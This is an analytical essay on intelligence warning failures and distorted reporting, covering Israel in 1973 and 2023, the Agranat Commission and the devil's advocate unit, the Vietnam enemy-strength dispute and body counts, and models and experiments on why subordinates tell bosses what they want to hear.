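The warning therefore got only one step up the chain of command. Any officer who took headquarters' view as settled might have stopped it there, as Gedalia did, even without having a closed mind. The documents probably would not have changed much had they gone further, because Zeira was already discounting warnings from people far more senior than a lieutenant.

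Information also stopped near the top of the chain of command. Zvi Zamir, then head of Mossad, told the commission that important information had not reached Prime Minister Golda Meir because officials were still debating whether they were looking at war or an exercise. Israel National News, reporting on his testimony when the defence ministry released it, quoted him as saying "we didn't want to give the Prime Minister an incomplete report". But she needed to know that her intelligence chiefs disagreed.

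Zamir met Marwan in London on the night of 5 October and learned that the attack would come the next day. His message reached Israel before dawn. Meir approved a large call-up that morning, but the attack began at about 2 p.m., before most reservists could reach the front. Israel held on and eventually drove both armies back, but lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

### The Agranat Commission

The government set up a commission of inquiry on 21 November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. It heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions before publishing its first report on 1 April 1974, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*. The report covered only the period before the war and made severe recommendations about individuals.

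| Officer | Post | Main criticism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Elazar | Chief of staff | Relied on Aman's assessment without forming his own; did not seek a partial call-up in time | Removal |
| Eli Zeira | Head of Aman | Held to the concept and gave overconfident assurances | Removal |
| Arieh Shalev | Zeira's deputy, in charge of research | Held to the concept | Removal |
| Yona Bandman | Head of the Egyptian desk | Held to the concept | Removal |
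| David Gedalia | Southern Command intelligence officer | Held back Siman-Tov's documents | Removal |
| Shmuel Gonen | Commander, Southern Command | Left the canal front poorly prepared | Suspension pending further inquiry |

The commission did not recommend that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan leave office. According to Jewish Virtual Library, it considered his responsibility outside its remit. Many Israelis thought Elazar was a scapegoat for the politicians. The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes the result as a political "earthquake" in which Meir resigned and the government fell.

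The commission also criticized the system. Aman had a near monopoly on national assessments, so when it was wrong, no other body had the staff or standing to contradict it. The commission wanted Mossad and the foreign ministry to do more research of their own and the prime minister to have an independent intelligence adviser. According to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, the commission also recommended how the government and the high command should divide responsibility and authority. It removed the people and proposed changes to the structure, so in effect it accepted both kinds of explanation.

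### Need for cognitive closure

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli historian of intelligence, thinks the people mattered more. In 2003 he and Arie Kruglanski, a social psychologist, argued that Zeira and Bandman had an unusually high need for cognitive closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity.

The idea of a need for closure comes from laboratory psychology. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes two tendencies that follow from it: "seizing", or settling on an answer as soon as possible, and "freezing", or holding on to it afterwards. Someone with a high need for closure looks at less evidence before deciding and is more likely to resent a colleague who reopens the question. Some people have a fairly stable tendency to need closure more than others, but time pressure, noise and fatigue raise the need, and having to justify a judgment to others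 can lower it.

Need for closure differs from authoritarianism mainly because it doesn't involve wanting a particular answer. A person with a high need for closure may have no particular respect for authority or convention, and would stick to an unorthodox answer as readily as to the official one. The two traits tend to occur together in questionnaire studies, but Zeira illustrates the difference. He was confident and showed little deference. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt for just such a crisis. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira refused to switch them on and let Elazar and Dayan believe they were working. Zeira disputed this. If Bar-Joseph is right, Zeira was deceiving his superiors to protect his assessment, which is almost the opposite of submitting to authority.

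Some of the evidence fits the theory well. Zeira thought that an intelligence chief served the chief of staff best by giving him a clear, sharp estimate, even though any mistake would then be sharp too. Colleagues remembered him belittling officers who raised the alarm, and Bandman refusing to change his drafts. The theory is also supported by the fact that others saw much the same material and reacted differently. Zamir was more worried than Zeira, and Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Aman's signals intelligence unit, asked for emergency measures and was turned down.

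But neither man took a test of the trait. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski inferred it from documents and from colleagues' recollections, many of which date from after the war, when everyone knew who had been wrong and some witnesses had reputations to protect. The explanation also risks being circular if the main sign of a closed mind is the mistake it is meant to explain. Elazar and Dayan accepted Zeira's estimate too, yet no one has attributed the trait to them. The evidence is still stronger than Dixon's for Haig, because it comes from many people who witnessed the behaviour in question.

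Bar-Joseph later extended the argument in a book with Rose McDermott, a political scientist. It pairs failures with successes in the same war, which partly avoids the problem of studying only disasters, and adds narcissism to the traits that matter. Reviewers in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, generally welcomed the book and, like Bar-Joseph and McDermott, doubted that reorganization can end intelligence failures.

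The theory is also less purely about personality than it seems. If circumstances can raise the need for closure, a commander who insists on a yes or no can create that need even in a patient analyst. Zeira gave definite estimates partly because he thought his job required them.

### The office for the opposite case

Aman's best-known reform after 1973 was to create a small internal review unit that argues against the prevailing assessment, whether or not its members believe the opposing case. Israelis call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

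Yosef Kuperwasser ran Aman's research division in the early 2000s. His *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes an office of experienced officers who criticize the analysts' products and write papers on unlikely but dangerous developments. Their papers go directly to the head of Aman and to senior decision-makers, so a superior in the research division cannot hold them back as Gedalia held back Siman-Tov's.

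Mossad and the foreign ministry also built up research staffs, but Aman kept the leading role in assessing the risk of war. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025) reviews this history for the Hoover Institution. Repeated inquiries led only to partial changes, which Roll blames on resistance within the institutions and on politicians who lacked the resolve to overcome it. The events of 2023 therefore tested the devil's advocate, but not everything that reformers had proposed.

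### A plan in Israeli hands

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to army findings that DW reported, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he became Hamas's leader in Gaza in 2017. Israeli intelligence, which named the plan "Jericho Wall", found an outline in 2018 and a much more detailed version in May 2022.

The plan was far bigger than anything the army had prepared for. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack assumed that several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. On 7 October, about 5,500 crossed through 114 breaches in the fence, behind a barrage of 3,889 rockets, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

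Most senior officers who discussed "Jericho Wall" thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build one day, as Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* explains. They believed Sinwar was pragmatic, feared Israel's response and wanted a long-term arrangement. They also thought Gaza's main threat was its roughly 15,000 rockets, and focused most of their intelligence effort on them. When Southern Command summarized a conference on a future campaign in November 2022, it devoted about one page in 60 to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

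Like the concept in 1973, these beliefs let analysts interpret an exercise as only an exercise. Aman had thought Egypt would not attack until it had certain weapons, and in 2023 it thought Hamas was neither able nor willing to carry out its own plan.

A few people disagreed. The best known is V., a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence branch. In July 2023 she analysed a Hamas exercise that resembled the plan. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes the email in which she insisted that the plan was realistic and meant to start a war. According to testimony reported by Ynetnews, only two or three fairly junior officers took this position.

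The border observers, who watched camera feeds from the fence for hours at a time, were more junior still. They were mostly conscripts, and nearly all were young women. They reported training, digging and unfamiliar men near the border. Survivors told journalists that officers had dismissed their reports, and some said that officers had threatened to punish them if they kept raising the subject. Such threats would be retaliation, though the public evidence is mainly the women's own accounts. Hamas killed 15 observers at the Nahal Oz base and abducted seven.

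V.'s case is more complicated. Court files released in October 2026 contain the defence of Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the division that guarded the Gaza border. *'Targeted killing'* (Ganot, 2026) reports his claim that he himself had ordered the analysis of Hamas exercises. Amidror said he was trying to separate what Hamas could really do from training meant to impress or motivate. He also cited his own message that there seemed to be "quite a lot of gold here to mine".

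He says he then called a discussion to challenge the division's assumptions. But according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), he did not invite V. and scheduled it for after the autumn holidays, the last of which was the day of the attack.

If Amidror's account is broadly true, he weighed V.'s warning when he read it, partly disagreed and was too slow, but did not suppress it. Keeping her out of the discussion, however, would have left his colleagues to hear her case from someone who doubted it. The files also show that Amidror and the army disagreed over whose job it was to warn of war. He argued that it was not the responsibility of division intelligence, and the army replied that it was part of his role. This disagreement emerged through a lawsuit after the war, and it should have emerged sooner.

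Farther up the chain of command, the plan did not reach some senior officers. On 27 July 2022 Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war with Hamas based on the plan, but Ynetnews reports that nothing followed. His successor, Shlomi Binder, never received a briefing on it, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Neither did Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023 and had previously led both Aman and Southern Command. Halevi says he learned of the plan only in late October, after the war had begun. Some of the senior officers who did see the 2022 version did not know that Israel had found its core four years earlier, so they could not tell how long Hamas had been working on it.

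Signs of unusual activity appeared in Gaza the night before the attack, which began at 6:29 a.m. Binder heard of them at 2:30 a.m. The offices of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the defence minister also received word, but the military secretaries did not wake either man.

### The inquiries

The army published its own findings in February 2025. Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, then asked a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to check the quality of that work. Turgeman's panel reviewed 25 inquiries and reported in November. Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, says it named six main causes, including a severe misreading of Hamas and a "lack of engagement" with "Jericho Wall". The findings that Israel National News summarized fault every level:

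- the General Staff underestimated the enemy
- the Operations Directorate did not prepare for a surprise war
- Aman missed Hamas's strategic development and gave no warning
- Southern Command and the Gaza Division neither gave warning nor adjusted their forces

The public has seen only a small part of the review. Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity* reports that the panel gave its conclusions on individual responsibility orally and left out several senior officers. According to DW, Zamir reprimanded some officers and ended the reserve service of the former heads of Aman, the Operations Directorate and Southern Command, who had all already resigned from active duty. *IDF formally dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over failures preceding Oct. 7* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army formally dismissed Amidror in September 2026, after judges had found the process lawful.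 Amidror says he is the only commander facing real consequences. A few weeks after the dismissal, the chief of staff gave V. a certificate for "intellectual courage and professionalism".

Zamir appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate how the army had handled "Jericho Wall". Numa was still investigating in July 2026, and his mandate does not cover politicians. That is a large gap because restraint towards Hamas was government policy, and officers who doubted that Hamas wanted calm were also questioning the basis of that policy.

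Only a state commission, whose members are appointed by the president of the Supreme Court, could examine the politicians using the same powers Agranat had. Three years after the attack, Israel had not set one up. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) traces how Netanyahu first promised that everyone, including himself, would have to answer, then said this must wait until the war ended, and later proposed that politicians choose the members. On 25 November 2026, a newly elected parliament passed a bill for a state commission at its preliminary reading, by 65 votes to 50. The bill needs three more readings (*Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, The Straits Times, 2026). Gadi Eisenkot, whose party proposed the bill, was chief of staff in 2018, when intelligence first found the plan, so a proper inquiry would probably question him too.

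### Why it happened again

Personality explains 2023 less well than 1973. In 1973 the head of Aman controlled the national estimate, and a different person in that post might well have warned of war. Between 2018 and 2023 Israel had three chiefs of staff and several heads of Aman and Southern Command, and none of them based the border's defence on the plan. They are unlikely to have all had closed minds. Hundreds of other people worked on Gaza and mostly agreed with one another.

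Israeli officers knew the history of 1973 very well, which may have made them feel safer than they were. That surprise attack came from two large national armies, but Brigadier General Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 on 7 October, told fellow officers "We did not see Hamas as an army" (Yehoshua, *October 7 was not an accident*). *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) also blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and a preference for technology over knowledge of the enemy's culture. Numa was shocked that serious people in intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). In Cohen and Gooch's terms, 1973 was a failure to anticipate, and 2023 was a failure both to anticipate and to learn.

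The devil's advocates did not make up for this. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams", temporary groups with orders to challenge its assumptions, including the belief that Hamas wanted to avoid a war. They delivered their conclusions at the end of September 2023 and, according to Ynetnews, largely agreed with the prevailing view. The teams came from the institution they were challenging and presumably worked from much the same evidence. Their failure shows that people ordered to challenge a view may still end up agreeing with it, though it does not prove that the permanent review unit failed in the same way.

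Assigned dissent also has a more general problem, because everyone knows the dissenter may not mean it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than someone playing devil's advocate. Aman already had a real dissenter in V., who had studied the exercise in detail and risked her standing by persisting. A meeting that included her would probably have been more useful than another red team.

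A review unit also cannot fix a failure to circulate intelligence. Even an excellent paper arguing that Hamas might carry out "Jericho Wall" would have puzzled a chief of staff who had never heard of the plan. Still, three months after the attack, Michael (2024) called this kind of supervision of intelligence indispensable in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book on the unit. That seems fair if the alternative is no review at all, since a unit can at least write down the opposing case and deliver it to senior leaders. But having one can also reassure leaders that someone has already tested their assumptions.

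### The cost of false alarms

Defenders of the officers point out that most warnings of war are false. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1%, and a warning sign, such as a large exercise near the border, appears in 80% of the months before an attack but also in 10% of ordinary months. When the sign appears, the chance of an attack rises to only about 7.5%, so roughly 12 of every 13 alarms will be false. A country that calls up its reserves each time will repeatedly take people from their jobs and may frighten its enemy into attacking first. Its soldiers will also stop taking alarms seriously.

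This is a strong argument against punishing every officer whose forecast is wrong. Until 7 October, those who said that Hamas was not about to attack had been right every day for years. But a sceptic who is right 12 times out of 13 can still be giving dangerous advice. At those odds, a call-up is worth ordering if it would prevent losses of more than about 13 times its cost in an attack, even though it will usually prove unnecessary.

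Some apparent false alarms may also have reflected real plans to attack. Sadat said he had postponed an attack in May 1973. The Israeli army now believes that Hamas came close to carrying out its plan at least twice in the two years before the October 2023 attack, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. At the time, each episode looked like further evidence that no attack would come.

Commanders could also have taken much smaller steps than calling up the reserves. In 1973 Zeira could have switched on the listening devices. In 2023 the army could have put a few more companies of soldiers on the border for the holiday or woken the defence minister. On the last night before the attack, even a small visible change at the fence might have shown Hamas which of its communications Israel was intercepting. That risk does not explain why nobody had told Halevi about the plan in the previous nine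 months.

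## Favourable reporting in Vietnam and Afghanistan

Israel's intelligence chiefs in 1973 and 2023 mostly believed the forecasts they gave. In Vietnam in 1967, several American officers defended an estimate of enemy strength that they did not believe, because their headquarters had already set a limit on it. Decades later, officers and officials described similar reporting habits in the peacetime US Army and in Afghanistan. Economists and psychologists have also explained how such habits can develop among ordinary people with ordinary bosses.

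### A ceiling of 300,000

The war in Vietnam had no front line to measure progress by, so American officials relied on statistics. One of the most important was the order of battle, a list of the enemy's units and their strengths. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21* explains that the US judged its chances of pacifying the country partly by the ratio of friendly to enemy troops. If the enemy was much larger than believed, the US would therefore have to send more troops or give up the war. General William Westmoreland's headquarters, MACV, was predicting a "crossover", the point at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them.

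In 1966 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, compared the official figures with captured documents. For Phu Yen province, the official estimate was 1,400 communists, but Viet Cong records listed 11,000. In August he circulated a memorandum arguing that the national total was up to 200,000 too low, and by December he put the total at 600,000. Few colleagues put it that high, but many thought he was broadly right. MACV's figure was 292,000, but according to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA's history of the dispute, the agency told the State Department in May 1967 that the total was probably around 500,000.

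Part of this was an honest disagreement about whom to count. MACV added a unit to its list only on strong evidence, such as prisoners or several documents from the unit's headquarters, so the list always lagged behind events. It also wanted to leave out the irregulars. These were part-time village militias whose numbers nobody knew well, and MACV thought they had little military value. The CIA agreed that the irregulars were not regular combat troops, but thought that the US had to cope with the whole insurgency.

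The Washington agencies drafted a joint estimate in August 1967, negotiated it with the US military command in Saigon (MACV) in September, and published the result in November. Walsh (1975), the CIA's associate deputy director for intelligence, gave the figures by category in a background paper for the agency's dealings with Congress.

| Category | Washington draft | MACV | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
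| Main and local forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

The published total was 133,000 to 158,000 lower than the draft's, and 120,000 of the difference came from giving no figure for the irregulars. The text still described them and warned that the whole communist organization was considerably larger than its military force, but a busy reader would have looked at the numbers.

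MACV's reasons for leaving out the irregulars are less convincing because two of its own officers did not believe the lower count. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the order-of-battle section, told a CIA officer in July 1967 that he personally agreed with the agency's estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in Saigon, admitted years later that he had not believed it either. He had argued for it because it was "the command position".

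Their superiors openly feared how the press would react. Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned that MACV had projected an image of success and that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher number. Ambassador Ellsworth Bunker and Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, made the same argument. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, told the CIA's chief negotiator, George Carver, over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

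These men differed in temperament and institution, but all had told the public that the war was going well. Any successor would have inherited those statements and the embarrassment of correcting them. In January 1964 Michael Forrestal, a White House aide, had already complained that the people running operations in Vietnam were also evaluating the results.

Carver at first cabled home that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", but a few days later he accepted most of its position. Adams said that a cable from Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had left the delegation no choice. Walsh insists that there was no such cable, and the witnesses consulted by the CIA's historian contradict one another. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember sending one, but that Carver already knew Helms wanted an agreed figure and didn't care what it was, so Carver may not have needed an order.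 Helms was also arguing with the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and may not have wanted a second dispute.

MACV then announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. Much of the apparent fall came from the change in categories. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy was "certainly losing".

### Warnings before the Tet Offensive

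On 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. Bob Layton, a CIA analyst in Saigon, had argued in three papers the previous November and December that evidence from captured documents and prisoners pointed to an all-out offensive, which would probably decide the future direction of the war.

Layton's second paper reached the White House within a week. Carver sent it to Rostow with a covering note saying that the paper was not the agency's considered view and rested on questionable assumptions. Most analysts at CIA headquarters agreed with Carver. They expected the enemy to continue a long war of attrition, since an all-out attack seemed irrational. Carver was passing on a professional judgment, so it is hard to call this suppression, but his note gave a reader who already believed that the enemy was fading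 a reason to ignore the warning. In the 1970s, Johnson and Rostow both cited Layton's paper as evidence that they had known what was coming.

In September 1967 Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments. Helms sent one with a note protesting that it did not give a true picture of the war. According to George Allen, Carver's deputy, Rostow removed the note before giving the president the list.

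### Adams's complaints

Many analysts in the CIA and the military thought the count was far too low, but according to a CIA review of a biography of Adams, only he kept contesting it after 1967. In May 1968 he filed a formal complaint with the agency's inspector general, accusing his superiors of misusing research staff, misdirecting their work, lacking the courage to present well-documented findings, and being slow to correct past mistakes.

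Formally, the agency took the complaint seriously. The inspector general investigated for about two months and rejected the charges. Because the charges involved Helms's own conduct, he appointed a board of senior CIA officials under his deputy, which reached the same conclusion in November. The agency then briefed the president's advisory board on intelligence, whose executive secretary met Adams in December. Helms also invited Adams to suggest reforms, which he submitted the following January.

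In December 1972 Adams returned to the inspector general with new accusations. He said that MACV's officers and the CIA's associate deputy director for intelligence had each fabricated statistics. The CIA forwarded the charge against MACV's officers to the Army, which replied that it had no authority to investigate a joint headquarters. Adams never put the charge against the CIA official in writing, so the inspector general dropped it. Adams resigned in 1973. The historian Edwin Moïse lists Adams's May 1975 article in *Harper's* among the main sources on the dispute, along with the evidence from the 1984–85 trial of Westmoreland's lawsuit against the broadcaster CBS. Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, testified at the trial that MACV's ceiling had been artificial.

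Walsh argues that the CIA did not suppress Adams's work, and cites official papers from 1966 to 1968 that used it or gave higher figures than MACV's. This is a fair point about the agency's internal reporting, but Adams had accused the holder of Walsh's post, and the agency had checked Walsh's paper with Carver. Adams could escalate his complaint, and he did so as far as he could, but at nearly every stage the people judging it either worked for the man it concerned or had no power over MACV.

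The number of irregulars is still uncertain. Carver maintained that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks proved the agreed figures roughly right, and the CIA's head of intelligence analysis called the evidence for higher figures "spongy". Even if the agreed figures were roughly right, MACV's staff had reported a number that some of them thought was wrong.

### Body counts

MACV's other main measure was the number of enemy dead. Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, and troops usually left the ground they had fought over, so a unit had little other evidence of success. Headquarters asked for a body count after each action and compared units by their counts. Many officers commanded a battalion for only about six months, and their promotion depended on the evaluation they earned in that time, so a high count helped the officer who reported it.

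Counting the dead was also dangerous, and the counts were hard to check. An officer might estimate the dead from a distance, add those he assumed the enemy had carried away, or count a dead villager as a guerrilla. The 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed in Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, but captured only 748 weapons. An internal military investigation later estimated that several thousand of the dead may have been civilians. The division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, pressed his subordinates hard for high counts and went on to a larger command. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and most said the counts were often inflated.

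Reports of heavy enemy losses and of a small remaining enemy force both made victory look near, but they were hard to believe together. If the enemy was as small as MACV reported and was losing that many men to combat and desertion, it should soon have been unable to fight. This inconsistency helped convince Adams that the list was missing a large part of the enemy.

### Impossible training requirements

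In 1970, researchers at the US Army War College found that inaccurate reporting was "rampant" in the Army. They quoted a captain who said that officers had to lie, cheat and steal to meet impossible demands and statistical requirements. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a later study from the same college, reached much the same conclusion.

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired Army officers, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians. They met captains at two training bases, majors at a staff college, former battalion and brigade commanders, and members of the Army staff in the Pentagon. Most at first denied ever reporting anything false, but after about 20 minutes they would start to use phrases such as "checking the box" and then give examples. Such discussions can uncover habits that people would deny in a questionnaire. However, Wong and Gerras did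 not take a random sample or report any rates, so their findings do not show how common these habits are.

Wong's earlier study of company commanders, in 2002, is the best evidence that some false reporting was unavoidable. He found that various headquarters required a total of 297 days of training from them, but they had only 256 days available. A commander who did nothing else could complete at most about 86% of it. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks before deploying.

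Officers told Wong and Gerras that a commander could not realistically report 86%. If every other company reported 100%, the honest commander would look like the only one who had failed. So a squad of nine would send its cleverest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. One unit in a war zone held its quarterly training on sexual assault by telling soldiers over the radio not to touch girls.

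The staff officers who received such reports often knew that they were inaccurate, since many had written similar ones themselves. This did not make the practice harmless, because officers disagreed about which falsehoods were trivial. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental weapon discharge, while others thought it a serious breach of discipline. A general who knows that some reports are false cannot tell which ones, so he may doubt the accurate ones too.

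Some of the examples concerned the war directly. One captain admitted changing a soldier's recorded distance from a bomb blast, because an accurate report might have led to the evacuation of a lieutenant during a handover and left troops without a leader. Another officer said that each new American commander would rate allied forces poorly on arrival and well by the time he left. Because successive commanders did this, individual character is an unlikely explanation. Each wanted credit for improvement, and a low rating at the start made the later gain look larger.

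### The Afghanistan interviews

The Washington Post (2019) published official interviews in which Americans who had worked on the war in Afghanistan described similar habits. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a federal agency, had conducted the interviews to draw lessons from the war. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,900 pages of notes and transcripts from more than 400 people interviewed between 2014 and 2018.

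Several of them said that officials at the military headquarters in Kabul and in the White House commonly distorted statistics to suggest that the US was winning. Colonel Bob Crowley, who advised American commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, said in 2016 that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". He called the surveys unreliable but said they reinforced the belief that everything the Americans were doing was right.

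Crowley's claim is probably too sweeping to be literally true. He spoke two or three years after the events, about a war that was going badly, and people in that position have reason to distance themselves from it. The newspaper also chose which quotations to publish. Still, John Sopko, who led SIGAR, told the newspaper's reporters that the documents showed officials had constantly lied to the American people.

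SIGAR's *Setting the record straight on the Afghanistan Papers* disputed that the newspaper had uncovered a secret history. It said the agency had written about the same problems for years, in seven reports on the lessons of the war and more than 300 audits and other products. If so, Congress and the public already had a source of bad news that did not pass through the commanders in Kabul. American troops still stayed until 2021, so an independent source of information does not guarantee that leaders will act on it.

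### Losses along the chain

Even when every officer passes on most bad news, much of it can be lost on the way up. Suppose a warning must pass through *n* ranks and each passes it on with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it reaches the top is then *pⁿ*. If five ranks each pass on 80% of warnings, only about 33% (0.8⁵) reach the top.

Softening has a similar effect. If a lieutenant puts the chance of an attack at 50% and each of five superiors cuts the figure by a fifth, the general reads 16%.

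Adding one direct route makes a warning much more likely to arrive. Suppose the person who sees the danger can also report it to an office next to the general, which passes on 80% of such reports. The warning is lost only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.67 × 0.2, or about 13%, so it arrives about 87% of the time. Even a direct route that works only half the time would double the chance of arrival from the original 33% to 66%. Without a direct route, each of the five ranks would have to pass on nearly 96% of warnings for 80% to reach the general.

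The calculation assumes that the ranks make independent decisions, which is often false. If everyone in the army accepts the same 80% of warnings and dismisses the same 20%, then 80% reach the top however many ranks there are, which is more than if each rank decided independently. But the direct route adds nothing, because the person who receives its warnings dismisses the same ones as everyone else. Layton's paper on the coming offensive had a short route to the White House, but it met the same disbelief there as at CIA headquarters.

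A direct route also carries more false alarms. Part of an officer's job is to keep weak reports from swamping his commander, so a low *p* is not always a fault. It is a fault when officers stop reports because the news is unwelcome.

### Prendergast's "yes men"

The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a boss who wants the truth can still train subordinates to agree with him. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simple version of the assumptions. A boss needs an estimate of a quantity whose true value nobody will ever learn, so he asks a subordinate for one. The subordinate can be more accurate by working harder, but the boss cannot see how hard he works. The boss therefore rewards him for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate. This is a sensible way to encourage effort, since someone who has done no work will usually be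 further off.

The problem begins when the subordinate can guess what the boss thinks. Suppose an analyst's own research puts the enemy at 500,000 and he gathers that his boss favours 300,000. Measure the uncertainty of each estimate by its variance, the average squared error, in arbitrary units:

- the analyst's research has a variance of 1
- the boss's estimate has a variance of 3
- the analyst's guess about the boss's estimate has a variance of 1

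Assume also that the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, and that the analyst has no other information. An analyst who wants the truth should give the boss's apparent view some weight, because the boss may know something. The correct weight is 1/(1 + 3 + 1), or 20%, which gives an estimate of 460,000. But an analyst who wants to be rewarded has to predict the boss's estimate, and his guess about the boss's view is much better evidence of that than his own estimate is. He should give the guess a weight of (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 80%, and report 340,000.

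Even if the boss knows the distortion is happening, he cannot easily undo it, because he would have to know exactly what the analyst thought his view was. He may also take the report of 340,000 as independent support for his own estimate, when the figure mostly reflects that estimate.

Nyman and Cummins' *Yes-Men in Tournaments* models employees competing for promotion. The employees become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. If everyone later learned the correct answer, the supervisor could reward accuracy and the distortion would disappear. The count of guerrillas in Vietnam fits both conditions fairly well, because MACV had committed itself to a figure and nobody could take a census of the Viet Cong.

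Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, so that its workers have less reason to slant their reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed, proving in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. So the distortion is not inevitable, but an army promotes people largely on their superiors' opinions and would find such a contract hard to write.

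Another objection is that the model predicts bosses will hide their opinions until subordinates have reported, so that the subordinates do their own research, but bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their views plain. Overcoming Bias suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. This describes MACV better than the original model does, because MACV's analysts knew the ceiling and the headquarters was trying to satisfy a White House that wanted evidence of progress.

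### The MUM effect

People also hold back bad news when they have nothing to gain by it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, from keeping mum about undesirable messages. In their experiment, a student who had come to take part in a study learned of a telephone message asking another participant, who had not yet arrived, to call home. Some students heard that the news from home was good, and others that it was bad. The experimenters then recorded what each student said when the other participant came in.

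Students who knew the news was good were more likely to mention it. Those who knew it was bad more often said only that there had been a call, even though they had not caused the bad news and the person receiving it had no power over them.

Rosen and Tesser later tested several explanations, including guilt, concern for the other person's feelings and fear of being disliked. In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate private discomfort from concern about appearances by having students tell another person how he had done on a test. The students were slower to report failure than success, but only when the other person could see them. This suggests that they hesitated partly to avoid looking callous.

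These experiments involved students and a single message, and the students did at least tell the other person to call home. The effect may be weaker in an army, because an officer has a duty to report and people may die if he stays silent. But he also has to face the recipient again, and the recipient writes his evaluation. The effect might be weaker in a written report to someone he never meets.

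### Honest reporters in the same system

Reports can become too favourable even without an authoritarian leader. The students in the MUM experiment had no leader, the boss in Prendergast's model wants an accurate answer, and the chain of five ranks loses most warnings even if every officer is fairly conscientious. A bad-tempered general would presumably make things worse by giving people another reason to stay silent, but replacing him with a kinder one would not fix the 41-day shortfall in a company's training year.

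Incentives are only part of the explanation, because people who faced the same ones behaved differently. Paul Kattenburg, a State Department specialist on Vietnam, told a meeting of senior officials in August 1963 that they understood very little about the country and were heading for disaster. They disregarded him, and his department later gave him what the CIA's history calls "Siberia-like assignments". In 1967 Hawkins privately told the CIA what he believed but still kept to his headquarters' ceiling. Allen was angry enough about the agreement in Saigon to consider resigning, but stayed. In laboratory games that reward people for appearing well informed, many participants report honestly even when lying would pay better.

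Leaders also responded differently to unwelcome intelligence. Rostow asked Allen whose side he was on. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, received much the same intelligence and had as much reason to want good news, since he had run the war from the start. But when he began to doubt MACV's claims of progress, he asked the CIA for a private assessment of the enemy's will to fight, and in April 1967 for regular estimates of enemy strength that the military had not approved. These requests in effect gave him a direct route to the CIA's judgements.

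In December 1963 McNamara gave the president a bleak private report on the war, but a week later he told a congressional subcommittee that the US still hoped to bring most of its troops home by the end of 1965. His case suggests that a leader's personality affects how hard he looks for bad news, but his position still affects what he says about it in public.

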